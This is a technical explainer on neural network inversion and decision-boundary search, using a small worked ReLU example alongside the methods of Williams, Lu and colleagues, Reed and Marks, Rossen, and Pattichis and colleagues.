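# Neural network inversion and boundary search: recovering a classifier's decision regions

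## Decision regions, decision boundaries and preimages

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs before adding them up. The trained network assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. The set of all inputs that share one label is a decision region. A classifier for handwritten digits has up to ten decision regions, which divide up the space of all images of the right size, including images of static and smudges.

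Nobody can determine these regions by inspecting the weights, because even a modest network has thousands of them and no single weight marks the edge of a region. Two families of algorithms recover the regions piece by piece. Inversion computes inputs that produce a given output, and boundary search looks for inputs at which two labels have equal scores. Researchers use the results to learn which features trigger a label and how small a change to an input can change its label.

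### From input to label

For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label. Most classifiers also pass the logits through softmax, a function that turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. With two classes A and B, whose logits are zA and zB, the softmax value of class A is

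pA = exp(zA) / (exp(zA) + exp(zB)).

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual convention of treating the softmax value for class A as the probability that the input belongs to class A. This value can overstate the true probability. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, report that many wrong predictions have very high softmax values.

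Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so anyone who only wants to locate the boundary can ignore it, as *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) points out. It does lose some information, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. For classes A and B, the score gap F is the logit of A minus the logit of B, which equals the logarithm of pA/pB. F is positive where A has the higher score, negative where B does, and zero where they tie.

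### The example network

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is small enough to solve by hand. It has two hidden units, and each applies a ReLU, the activation function that passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. One unit computes ReLU(x1+x2), the other ReLU(x1−x2). The logit of class A is always 2. The logit of class B is the sum of the two units. The score gap, A's logit minus B's, is therefore

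F = 2 − ReLU(x1+x2) − ReLU(x1−x2).

A unit is on when the input to its ReLU is positive. The activation pattern lists which units are on, so two units allow four patterns. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) splits a pair of ReLUs into the same four cases, because within each case each ReLU multiplies its input by one or zero and the network becomes linear (up to an added constant). In the example network, the two diagonals through the origin divide the plane into four quarters, one for each pattern.

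| Units on | Where | F | Gradient of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | right quarter: x1+x2 > 0 and x1−x2 > 0 | 2 − 2x1 | (−2, 0) |
| only ReLU(x1+x2) | top quarter: x1+x2 > 0 and x1−x2 ≤ 0 | 2 − x1 − x2 | (−1, −1) |
| only ReLU(x1−x2) | bottom quarter: x1+x2 ≤ 0 and x1−x2 > 0 | 2 − x1 + x2 | (−1, 1) |
| neither | left quarter: x1+x2 ≤ 0 and x1−x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | (0, 0) |

The gradients hold inside each quarter; on the diagonals themselves F has a crease.

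Setting F to zero in each row gives the decision boundary. In the right quarter, the boundary is the vertical segment x1 = 1 from (1, −1) to (1, 1). From (1, 1), it bends left and continues indefinitely along the line x1 + x2 = 2, passing through (0, 2). From (1, −1), it continues indefinitely along the mirror-image line x1 − x2 = 2, passing through (0, −2). The left quarter contains no boundary because F equals 2 everywhere in it. Class A lies to the left of the boundary and class B to the right.

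At the origin the logits are 2 and 0, so the label is A, with a softmax value of 0.88. At (0.5, 0) the logits are 2 and 1, so the label is still A, but its softmax value falls to 0.73. At (2, 0) the logits are 2 and 4, so the label is B.

### What counts as a boundary point

With two classes, a boundary point is an input where F is zero and each class has a softmax value of one half. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call it a flip point.

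With more than two classes, a tie between two of them is not enough to put an input on a decision boundary. Suppose the example network had a class C with a constant logit of 3. A and B would still tie along the bent line, but every point on that line would have the logits 2, 2 and 3 and the label C. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) therefore requires two equal logits and no larger logit among the other classes. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary require every other score to be strictly lower, which also excludes the points where three classes meet. Other papers omit the condition on the remaining classes. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the boundary between a class and a neighbouring class by F = 0 alone, and *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does the same for any two classes. This omission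 causes no problems close to an input whose nearest rival class is already known, but in a search over the whole input space it can produce points deep inside the region of a third class. A boundary point should therefore be defined as an input where two classes tie for the largest logit.

Such points exist between any two inputs with different labels. The common activation functions are continuous, so the logits cannot jump, and somewhere on any path from one label to another the largest logit has to pass from one class to the next. At that place two classes tie. (On a path from A to B the tie may involve some third class whose region lies in between.)

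Ties are also rare. In a space of d dimensions, the boundary is normally a surface of d−1 dimensions, and Cao and colleagues reject random sampling as a way of finding it because it takes up a negligible part of the input space. The label need not change at a tie. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary note that F could touch zero without changing sign, though they consider this extremely unlikely. In a ReLU network, a tie can also fill a whole region. If the constant logit of class A were 0 instead of 2, A and B would tie throughout the left quarter of the plane, and no input would have A as its sole winner. Such exact coincidences need finely tuned weights, but an algorithm that tests only for F = 0 cannot distinguish them from points where the label changes.

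Fawzi and colleagues note that the gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary at an ordinary boundary point. In the example network, the gradient (−2, 0) is perpendicular to the vertical segment and points left towards class A, the direction in which F increases.

### Preimages, and why inversion has no single answer

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs whose output falls within it. A preimage can be empty. In the example network, no input produces the logits (3, 1), because the logit of class A is always 2. The preimage of (2, 1) has the same shape as the decision boundary at half the size: x1 = 0.5 for |x2| ≤ 0.5, then x1+x2 = 1 above and x1−x2 = 1 below. The preimage of (2, 0) is the entire left quarter.

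*A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) describes network inversion as usually ill-posed, because an output may have no solution or several, and a tiny change in the output can change the solutions abruptly. The example network has all of these problems. The inputs that give a B logit of 0.01 form a bent line, those that give 0 fill a quarter of the plane, and no input gives −0.01.

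One cause of the non-uniqueness is having more inputs than outputs. Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, observe that in such networks infinitely many inputs produce the same output. (When there are more outputs than inputs, most target outputs have no solution.) Image classifiers have more inputs than outputs, with hundreds or thousands of pixels and far fewer classes. But the example network has two inputs and two outputs and still has infinitely many solutions, partly because its constant logit carries no information about the input and partly because of its ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative number, so later layers cannot recover the original value. Forets and Schilling state the general result for networks built from such piecewise-linear functions: the preimage of even a single output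 is a union of unbounded polyhedra, regions with flat sides that extend to infinity. Running an input through the network and then inverting the output returns the original input and, in general, many others, as when the point (−1, 0) returns the whole left quarter.

An algorithm that returns one input therefore gives only one member of a large set. According to *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), the starting point, the regulariser (an added preference for natural-looking inputs, also called a prior) and the path of the optimiser determine which one. A reconstructed image that looks like a clean handwritten 7 may therefore look that way because of the prior. The preimage also contains far less tidy images. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) computed images that mostly look like random noise, yet digit classifiers give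 the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9 for these images.

### Vectors, labels and ties as search targets

A search can prescribe a complete output vector, a label, or a tie, and the choice determines how much freedom remains.

An output vector fixes every score. If the target consists of probabilities, a search that converts them to logits can miss valid solutions. Pattichis and colleagues invert softmax by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms, which recovers the logits up to an unknown constant. For the target (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives the logits (0, 0), but the example network produces equal probabilities only at the logits (2, 2). A search for exactly (0, 0) would therefore fail, even though every point on the decision boundary is a solution. Some probability targets do have no solution. F never exceeds 2 in the example network,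 so no input gives class A a probability above 0.88, and a target of 0.9 cannot be reached.

Prescribing a label requires only that its logit exceed the others, which is an inequality on the outputs rather than an equation. Forets and Schilling accordingly compute the decision region of a two-class network as the preimage of a half-space, the set of outputs on one side of the line where the two logits are equal. Finding one input with the prescribed label is easy, but it reveals little about where the region's edge lies. For example, the inputs (−100, 0) and (0.99, 0) satisfy a request for class A equally well.

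A tie requires the difference between two logits, F, to be zero. Their common value can be anything, provided no third logit is larger. If the logits vary independently, then for a digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes, a label leaves all 784 dimensions free, a tie leaves 783, a full set of probabilities leaves 775, and a full set of logits leaves 774. Even fixing every logit therefore removes only ten dimensions from the search.

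### What the searcher can see

How a search proceeds depends on its access to the classifier. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorted methods by the information they use, and its categories are still in use. Gradient-based methods need white-box access, which means the searcher knows the weights and can compute gradients. Score-based methods use the logits or probabilities that the classifier returns for submitted inputs. Decision-based methods use only the predicted label. Each input the searcher submits is called a query.

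The usual terms blur these distinctions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "black-box" both for attacks that use scores and for attacks that use only labels. Its "white-box" attacker knows the training data as well as the architecture and weights. Inversion and boundary search need only the architecture and weights, which Carlini and Wagner assume the attacker has, because these are enough to compute every gradient.

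With white-box access, a searcher at the point (0.5, 0) in the example network can compute the gradient (−2, 0) directly. With scores, the searcher can query (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0), obtain probabilities of 0.731 and 0.690 for class A, convert them to score gaps of 1.0 and 0.8, and infer a slope of −2, which correctly places the boundary at x1 = 1. With label-only access, both queries return "A", and the searcher learns nothing about the distance or direction of the boundary. Label-only access provides the least information but is the most realistic, since, as Brendel and colleagues argue, deployed systems rarely reveal their scores.

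When access to a classifier is restricted, one can train a substitute network and search it with full knowledge of its weights. This search finds points on the substitute's boundary, and only queries to the original classifier can show whether those points are anywhere near the original's boundary.

### How far is far

Many search methods look for a boundary point close to a given input. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to flip the label, so it depends on how distance is measured. The two most common measures are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. In the example network, the boundary point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the origin under both measures. The corner (1, 1) is at distance 1.41 under ℓ2 but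 still 1 under ℓ∞, because moving the second coordinate as far as the first does not increase the largest change.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can disagree about which of two changes to an image is smaller. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 under both. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 under ℓ∞ but 2.8 under ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best and concede that none matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. In other kinds of data, features can also have different units. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary insist on normalising the features and weighting them by importance before measuring distances, because otherwise a distance would add years of age to dollars of income.

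## Inverting a network by optimizing its input

Training adjusts a network's weights until known inputs produce the right outputs. Gradient inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the network produces a chosen output. *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986) presented inversion as one of three problems about inputs, weights and outputs, alongside training and the forward pass, which computes the output from the input and the weights.

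### Gradient descent on the input

The search starts from a guess at the input and repeats four steps.

1. Run the current input forward through the network to get its output.
2. Subtract the target output from it. Half the sum of the squared differences is the error E.
3. Send the differences backwards through the network, layer by layer, down to the input. This is backpropagation, the use of the chain rule by which networks are trained, except that it computes how E changes with each input coordinate instead of with each weight.
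4. Move the input a little way against this gradient: x becomes x − η∇E, where η is the step size.

*The Algorithm* (1995), a page from the manual of the SNNS network simulator, describes an inversion procedure that starts from a uniform input pattern and stops once the distance between output and target falls below a limit the user sets.

Williams tried the method on a small network that turned spelling into sound. The inputs encoded three letters, and the output was the speech sound of the middle one. He trained the network on seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was and won) and then ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. The inputs for unknown letters all started at the same low value, typically 0.1, and about 50 repetitions with a step size of 0.1 usually brought the output close to the target. He presented the sounds one at a time. After the first two sounds of "was" and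 "won", the strongest letters spelled "wos" in both cases, and the sound of the final consonant determined the vowel. Williams pointed out that the network and the problems were very simple, and left open whether a much larger network would give similar results.

Linden and Kindermann (1989) independently developed the same method in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. They proposed using it to examine trained networks, for example to detect features or test reliability. They also noted that the answer is not unique and depends on the starting point. Linden (1992) set out the order of events in a Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion*, and named Williams's paper as the earliest he had found.

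The example network shows both the method and this dependence. With the logits (2, 2) as the target, a successful search ends on the decision boundary. The logit of class A is always 2, so only B's logit contributes to the error, and E equals ½F².

From the starting point (0.2, 0.6), the two hidden units receive 0.8 and −0.4. The first is on and outputs 0.8, the second is off, and the logits are 2 and 0.8. B's logit is 1.2 below its target. Backpropagation carries this difference of −1.2 through the first unit to both inputs, while the second unit blocks it. The gradient of E is (−1.2, −1.2), so a step size of 0.25 adds 0.3 to each coordinate.

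| Steps taken | Input | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.65, 1.05) | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0.725, 1.125) | 0.15 |
| limit | (0.8, 1.2) | 0 |

As long as the activation pattern stays the same, each step multiplies F by 1 − η‖∇F‖², where ‖∇F‖² is the squared length of the gradient of F. In the top quarter of the plane, ‖∇F‖² is 2 and η is 0.25, so each step multiplies F by 1 − 0.25 × 2 = ½. After seven steps, F is below 0.01.

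### Where the descent stops

A step size that suits one activation pattern can be wrong for another. In the right quarter the squared length of the gradient is 4, so a step size of 0.25 gives a factor of zero, and a single step from (0.5, 0) lands exactly on the boundary at (1, 0). A step size of 0.75 still works from (0.2, 0.6), although the search now jumps from one side of the boundary to the other as it closes in. From (0.5, 0) the same step size is too large. The first step overshoots to (2, 0), which takes F from 1 to −2, and the second goes back to (−1, 0), which is in the left quarter, where the gradient is zero and the search ends for good. (Root-finding methods, one of them from 2026, work out the length of the step from the gradients instead.)

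If a search starts in the left quarter, for example at (−1, 0.3), both units receive negative numbers and pass back no gradient. The gradient of E is then zero although F is 2. No step size helps, so the search has to start somewhere else. Networks of the 1980s mostly used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped curve is never completely flat, but far from its middle the gradient is so small that the effect is much the same in practice.

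This makes failures hard to interpret. No input to the example network produces the logits (3, 1), and a descent towards them from (0.2, 0.6) settles at (0.3, 0.7) with an error of 0.5. The stalled search at (−1, 0.3) ends with an error of 2 even though its target, (2, 2), has infinitely many solutions. A leftover error can mean that the target is impossible or that the search got stuck, and the two cases cannot be distinguished by its size. Success is much easier to judge, since one forward pass confirms that the input produces the target to within the chosen tolerance.

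Even when gradient inversion succeeds, it returns a solution that is easy to reach from the start, which need not be the nearest one or any other in particular. The descent from (0.2, 0.6) moved 0.85 to reach the boundary at (0.8, 1.2), but the boundary point (1, 0.6) is only 0.8 away. The search missed it because the gradient in the top quarter depends only on the slanted line x1 + x2 = 2, not on the vertical segment beyond the crease. Williams recognized that the problem is underdetermined and suggested looking for solutions that are nearest in some sense to a given starting point.

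### Making the output a constraint

Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, call the results of gradient inversion "random inversions", because they depend mainly on starting points that are usually random. Their alternative separates the condition that an input must meet from the preference that selects among the inputs that meet it:

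minimize p(x) subject to f(x) = y and a ≤ x ≤ b.

Here f is the trained network, y is the required output, and a and b are the lowest and highest allowed values of each input coordinate. The condition f(x) = y restricts x to the preimage of y, and optimizing the objective p selects one point from it. Lu and colleagues use three kinds of objective. Minimizing or maximizing a single coordinate gives its extreme values for the output y. Doing the same with a weighted sum of coordinates gives the extremes for a group of inputs, such as the pixels in one part of an image. Minimizing the distance to a chosen reference point gives the solution nearest to it. The required output can also be an interval.

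On the boundary of the example network, with both inputs limited to values between −3 and 3, the smallest x1 is −1, at the points (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the largest is 1, all along the vertical segment. The two searches for these values establish that x1 lies between −1 and 1 everywhere on this part of the boundary, whereas random inversions would only have supplied examples, however many were run. Without the input limits, x1 would have no minimum, because the two slanted lines extend to the left forever. The solution nearest to (0.2, 0.6) is (1, 0.6), which gradient descent did not find.

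The problem is hard to solve because a network's output is a nonlinear function of its input. The equality constraint is therefore nonconvex, and a solver can return a solution that is only locally optimal. For larger networks, Lu and colleagues replace each sigmoid curve with straight segments, typically joining 14 points between −16 and 16. They then search the simplified network with a modified version of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear problems. This still does not guarantee the best solution, and the answer is only as accurate as the straight-segment approximation. In a test on a tiny network, a search for an output of 0.9 returned an input whose true output was 0.909, because the constraint is enforced exactly only on the simplified network.

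### The trouble with a distance penalty

There is a cheaper way to look for a solution near a reference point r, which Linden and Kindermann had tried: keep gradient descent and add the distance to the error,

E = output error + λ × (squared distance from x to r),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Lu and colleagues reject this formulation. If λ is large, the penalty pins the input to the reference point, and unless that point happens to produce the required output already, no exact solution exists. If λ is small, the search may find an input closer to the reference than a random inversion would be, but usually not the nearest one, since the output error dominates the search.

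To compute the effect in the example network, let the reference point be (0.5, 0) and minimize ½F² + ½λ × (squared distance). In the right quarter the minimum lies at x1 = (4 + 0.5λ)/(4 + λ) and x2 = 0, which is short of the boundary at x1 = 1 for every positive λ. With λ = 1 the search stops at (0.9, 0), where F is still 0.2 and the label is still A. With λ = 0.1 it stops at x1 = 0.988, and with λ = 100 it stops at x1 = 0.519, close to the reference point.

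Lu and colleagues add a counterexample in which the target output is 0.5 and the network has six inputs, two hidden units and one output. With the penalty in place, gradient descent had not converged after 10,000 iterations, even when λ was small.

Their objection holds for a fixed λ but does not rule out penalties altogether. In the example, the solution approaches (1, 0), the true nearest boundary point, as λ shrinks towards zero. A search can therefore solve the problem repeatedly with smaller and smaller λ, starting each time from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues mention that many solvers for constrained problems work through such a sequence of unconstrained ones. The result of a single search with a convenient λ may not lie on the boundary, so a user needs to check F before reporting it as a boundary point.

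Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1999), in their survey *Inversion of feedforward neural networks*, describe another way to restrict the input with little computation, by alternating between inversion and the restriction. Suppose the solution must have x2 = 0 and gradient inversion has reached (0.8, 1.2). Setting x2 to zero gives (0.8, 0) and raises F from 0 to 0.4. Another descent step of size 0.25 then leads to (1, 0), which lies on the boundary and meets the restriction. Jensen and colleagues report that this method works in many cases, which does not mean it always converges.

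### Flowers and digits that no one would recognize

Lu and colleagues used the constrained method to look for inputs that a network classifies without good reason. Ordinary test data rarely contain such inputs, because test and training data come from the same source.

The first test used Fisher's iris data, which record four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three varieties. A network with three hidden units was trained on 60 of the flowers. Among the remaining 90, it correctly classified 100% of the setosa flowers, 93.3% of the versicolor and 96.7% of the virginica. Lu and colleagues then took the network's outputs for the 30 setosa flowers in the test set. For each output, they computed the inputs with the smallest and largest possible value of each measurement. The network classified all 240 of these inputs as setosa, and each had at least one measurement close to zero, which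 no real iris has.

The searches were for extreme values and, as expected, returned extreme inputs, but they also showed how extreme an input could be while the network still gave the required output. The setosa region extends well beyond where real setosa flowers lie, which 90 correctly chosen test flowers could not have shown. It is less clear that the network made 240 mistakes, as Lu and colleagues conclude, because it was trained only on irises and so was never trained to treat impossible flowers differently from possible ones.

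Lu and colleagues tested a network on 35-pixel images of printed digits. They trained it on ten standard digits and 540 copies with three randomly placed dots. They first tried random test images, made by adding five dots to the standard "0", and the network labelled nine out of ten as "0", including at least one that a person might not have. But mapping a region with random images is slow, since there are more than 34 billion possible 35-pixel images even in pure black and white. The constrained search was more systematic. It showed that each of five pixels could take any value from white to black while the network's output stayed the same as for the standard "0". Lu and colleagues also minimized and maximized the total darkness of the image, and of its upper middle part, for each of the ten digits. The network classified all of the resulting images as the intended digits, and a few vaguely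 resembled a 7 or a 9.

The largest test used handwritten digits from ZIP codes, in images of 16 by 16 pixels. Lu and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden units on only 500 of the 7,291 training images, because the full set was hard to learn. It correctly classified 78.1% of the 2,007 official test images and 82.9% of the 6,791 images left out of training. They then chose 15 areas of the image and, for each of the ten digits, made each area as light and as dark as possible while keeping the network's output the same as for a real handwritten example. The network classified all 300 resulting images as digits, although none was recognizable as one.

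This classifier was weak even for its time, so the result alone does not show that a well-trained network would behave the same way. However, recent digit classifiers also accept noise-like images, which suggests that better training does not fix the problem. Each search looked for an input that reproduced the network's full output for a real digit, such as a 3, rather than just its label. The meaningless image and the real digit therefore have the same output, apart from a small error from the straight-line approximation, so rejecting inputs with unconvincing scores would not filter out the meaningless images without also rejecting the real digits.

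The main drawback of the constrained search was computing time. On the workstation that Lu and colleagues used, each printed-digit inversion took about 8 seconds, roughly 400 times as long as the 0.02 seconds for gradient inversion. Each ZIP-code inversion took about 14 minutes, so the 300 images needed some 70 hours. Computers are faster now, but gradient inversion is still the faster way to find a single input with a given output. The constrained search is worth the extra time for finding the extent of a region, or when the solutions have a further use, as when Lu and colleagues added them to the training data to correct a misplaced boundary.

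### Searching with a population

Both methods return one input per search, whereas evolutionary inversion works with a population of inputs and returns many solutions together. Reed and Marks (1995), in *An evolutionary algorithm for function inversion and boundary marking*, use such an algorithm to spread points evenly over a surface f(x) = c, the set of inputs where a function f equals c. If f is the score gap F and c is zero, this surface is the decision boundary of a two-class network.

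The general method comes from genetic algorithms, which Reed and Marks described in an earlier introduction, *Genetic Algorithms and Neural Networks* (1992). The algorithm scores each candidate and copies candidates in proportion to their scores. It then exchanges parts between pairs of copies and makes small random changes. For inversion, a suitable score rises as f(x) gets closer to c.

Suppose a population for the example network includes (−1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.6), (0.9, 0) and (0, −1.9), where F is 2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The algorithm copies the last two points most often, and random changes move some copies closer to the boundary. A copy of (0.9, 0) might become (1.02, 0.1), where F is −0.04. The algorithm makes few or no copies of (−1, 0.3), where gradient descent stops. The surviving points already lie near two parts of the boundary, the vertical segment and the lower slanted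 line. A gradient search would need two well-chosen starting points to find both.

Selection by closeness alone would not keep the population spread out. Reed and Marks note in their introduction that the candidates in a genetic algorithm tend to cluster around a good solution in the late stages. Clustering is harmless when one solution is enough, but marking a boundary requires points spread along it. To distribute the candidates evenly, the algorithm must also discourage clustering, for instance by giving a lower score to candidates with close neighbours.

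The method needs no gradients, so it works when only the scores are visible, and for functions with jumps or flat stretches. It needs many evaluations, but these can run in parallel. Reed and Marks had in mind control and power systems, where an operator wants to know the limits of safe operation to stay away from them. Jensen and colleagues also list sonar analysis as a use of inversion. *Neural network explanation using inversion* (Saad and Wunsch, 2006) uses both gradient and evolutionary inversion to extract readable rules from a network.

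Covering the boundary evenly is realistic only when the network has few inputs. Twenty points, spaced 0.1 apart, are enough for the vertical segment in the example network. The boundary of a classifier for 784-pixel images has 783 dimensions, so ten points along each dimension would require 10^783 points. A population still provides several different solutions there, but it cannot outline the boundary.

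### Priors for image networks

Gradient inversion came back into use in the 2010s, when researchers applied it to deep networks trained on photographs. These networks have so many inputs that an unrestricted search usually produces an image resembling noise. Researchers therefore added a prior to the search to obtain images a person could interpret.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) looked for an image that represents a whole class. They maximized the class's logit minus λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, a penalty that discourages extreme pixel values. They used the logit rather than the softmax value because a search can raise the softmax value just by lowering the logits of other classes. The resulting images show recognizable parts of the object, often repeated across the picture.

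The same objective for class B in the example network is B's logit minus λ(x1² + x2²). In the right quarter B's logit is 2x1, and the maximum lies at (1/λ, 0). With λ = 0.5 this is (2, 0), which the network labels B. With λ = 2 it is (0.5, 0), where B's logit is 1 and A's is 2, so the network labels this "typical B" as A. With λ = 0 there is no maximum, and x1 grows without limit. The strength of the prior determines how far the search goes, and the prior also partly determines its direction. Class B includes (0, 3) and all points far enough to the right, but an observer who saw only (2, 0) could conclude that its members have x2 close to zero. The search result has x2 = 0 because, in the right quarter, any other value of x2 adds to the penalty without raising the logit.

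Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, set a much stricter target. They passed a photograph through a network, recorded all the values in one layer, and searched for an image that reproduces them. They used two priors in the search. One limits the overall size of the pixel values. The other, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes speckle and favours smooth patches. From the early layers they recovered images close to the original photograph. The deeper layers gave less faithful images, in which parts of the objects were still visible but had changed position or shape.

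Here the prior fills in what the layer has lost. If a layer completely discards fine grain, the preimage contains a smooth version of the photograph, a grainy one and countless others, and total variation selects the smooth one. The smoothness of the result then comes from the prior, whereas a contour that appears only when the target values come from a particular photograph must depend partly on those values. Repeating the search with a different prior helps to separate these two sources of detail, because the target values did not fix any detail that changes with the prior.

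These priors are weighted penalties of the kind Lu and colleagues objected to, and they also pull the result away from the target. Again, a forward pass can check the result. If the final image produces the required output, it belongs to the preimage, however the search found it. The 300 ZIP-code images are therefore evidence of what a region contains, even though Lu and colleagues went looking for odd ones.

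A natural-looking result is much weaker evidence about the rest of the region. If Lu and colleagues had added a strong preference for smooth, digit-like strokes, their searches might have returned passable digits and missed the unrecognizable images in the same decision regions. A search for errors should therefore use a weak prior or none. In engineering design, however, a solution far from the data is likely to be useless. *Autoinverse* (Ansari et al., 2022) inverts networks that approximate a physical process, and steers the search towards inputs close to reliable training data by minimizing the network's predictive uncertainty along with the output error. This keeps the search away from the regions where the network is least reliable, which a search for errors needs to visit.

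## Inverting layer by layer and with a trained generator

Gradient inversion treats a network as one function and repeatedly corrects a guess at its input. Backward inversion starts from the output and undoes the network's operations in reverse order. In *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (1990), Rossen derived a formula that does this without iteration for a network with one hidden layer.

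### Undoing one layer at a time

For a classifier with softmax and several layers, the method has five steps.

1. Convert the target probabilities to logits by taking their logarithms and subtracting the average.
2. If the layer ends in an activation function, apply the inverse of that function to each value.
3. Subtract the constants that the layer adds (its biases) and multiply by the pseudoinverse of its weight matrix W. The result is the shortest vector that W maps to the required values, provided such a vector exists.
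4. Add any vector from the null space of W, the directions in which the layer's input can change without changing its output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer, then run the resulting input forward to check it.

Rossen computes the pseudoinverse with the singular value decomposition, which splits W into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes by factors called singular values, and a second rotation. The pseudoinverse reverses the rotations and divides by each nonzero singular value. The input directions that W maps to zero make up the null space, so one computation provides what both step 3 and step 4 need. If the first answer is physically impossible or unsuitable, Rossen suggests searching the null space for a vector that improves it when added.

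The formula can fail in two ways. Rossen's networks use sigmoid units with outputs between −1 and 1, so if the pseudoinverse gives a hidden value of 1.3, no input to the sigmoid can produce it. There may also be no vector that gives the values step 3 requires. Rossen's condition, meant to guarantee a correct answer, is that the network has at least as many inputs as outputs and that the rank (the number of nonzero singular values) of the first weight matrix is at least that of the second.

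This condition is not sufficient. Suppose one input feeds two hidden units with weights 1 and 0, and the output unit adds the two hidden values. Both parts of the condition hold. For a sum of 0.8, the pseudoinverse gives hidden values of 0.4 and 0.4, but the second unit always outputs zero. The formula therefore returns an input that gives a sum of 0.4, although another input would give 0.8. Requiring the rows of every weight matrix to be linearly independent would rule this out, but then no layer could be wider than the one before it.

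Small singular values make the inversion unstable because the pseudoinverse divides by them. With a singular value of 0.01, a change of 0.02 in the target can move the hidden values by 2, the full width of the sigmoid's range. Rossen warns that if the singular values differ by much more than a factor of ten, random changes to a workable output will often make it impossible to invert.

### The null space of the example network

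In the example network, F is zero when the two hidden values add up to 2. The weights from the hidden units to B's logit are (1, 1). Their pseudoinverse splits the total evenly and gives the hidden values (1, 1). Both are positive, so the ReLUs left them unchanged. Solving the first layer's equations, x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 1, gives the input (1, 0), which is in the middle of the vertical segment of the boundary.

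The null space of (1, 1) consists of the multiples of (1, −1), because raising one hidden value and lowering the other by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged. Adding (t, −t) to the hidden values (1, 1) gives (1 + t, 1 − t), which corresponds to the input (1, t). As t runs from −1 to 1, this input traces the whole vertical segment. Beyond those limits one hidden value would be negative, which a ReLU cannot output. At t = 1.5 the method computes the hidden values (2.5, −0.5) and, without a check on the sign, returns the input (1, 1.5). The actual hidden values at that input are 2.5 and 0, so F is −0.5 and the point lies inside class B.

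The two slanted lines of the boundary, which are still missing, come from the ReLUs and not from a null space. At t = 1 the hidden values are (2, 0), and the second ReLU outputs 0 for any input −s with s ≥ 0. Solving x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = −s gives the point (1 − s/2, 1 + s/2), which moves along the upper slanted line as s grows. A backward method for ReLU networks therefore has to choose both an input value for every unit that is off and a null-space vector for every layer.

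The first layer of the example network has no null space, since its two weighted sums determine both inputs. In image classifiers, the first layer often accounts for most of the freedom in choosing an input that gives the same output. If 784 pixels feed 100 hidden units, the layer's null space has at least 684 dimensions.

### Noise-like digits from five networks

Pattichis and colleagues avoided the problem with ReLUs by using SELU, an activation function that slightly enlarges positive values and maps negative ones to between about −1.76 and 0. SELU never gives two inputs the same output, so it has an inverse. They trained three fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks had one, two and six linear layers, each followed by a SELU, and reached validation accuracies of 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9%. During inversion, they added a random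 null-space vector with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each layer. To keep the pseudoinverse stable, they set the smallest singular values to zero when the ratio of the largest to the smallest exceeded a limit such as 100.

The backward method does not apply to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from them in attention layers. For these networks Pattichis and colleagues start from a random image and use the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a root-finding method. In its standard form, the algorithm computes each step Δx from

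(JᵀJ + μI) Δx = −Jᵀr,

where r is the difference between the output and the target, J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, I is the identity matrix and μ is a damping factor. With μ near zero, the step goes to the point where a linear approximation predicts the target. A larger μ shortens the step and turns it towards the gradient.

When F is the only output and its target is zero, the step in the example network is −F∇F / (‖∇F‖² + μ). From (0.2, 0.6) with μ = 0, the step is (0.6, 0.6), which lands exactly on the boundary at (0.8, 1.2). Gradient descent approached the same point over many steps. With μ = 2, the step is (0.3, 0.3), the same as gradient descent's first step. Like gradient descent, this method stalls in the left quarter of the plane.

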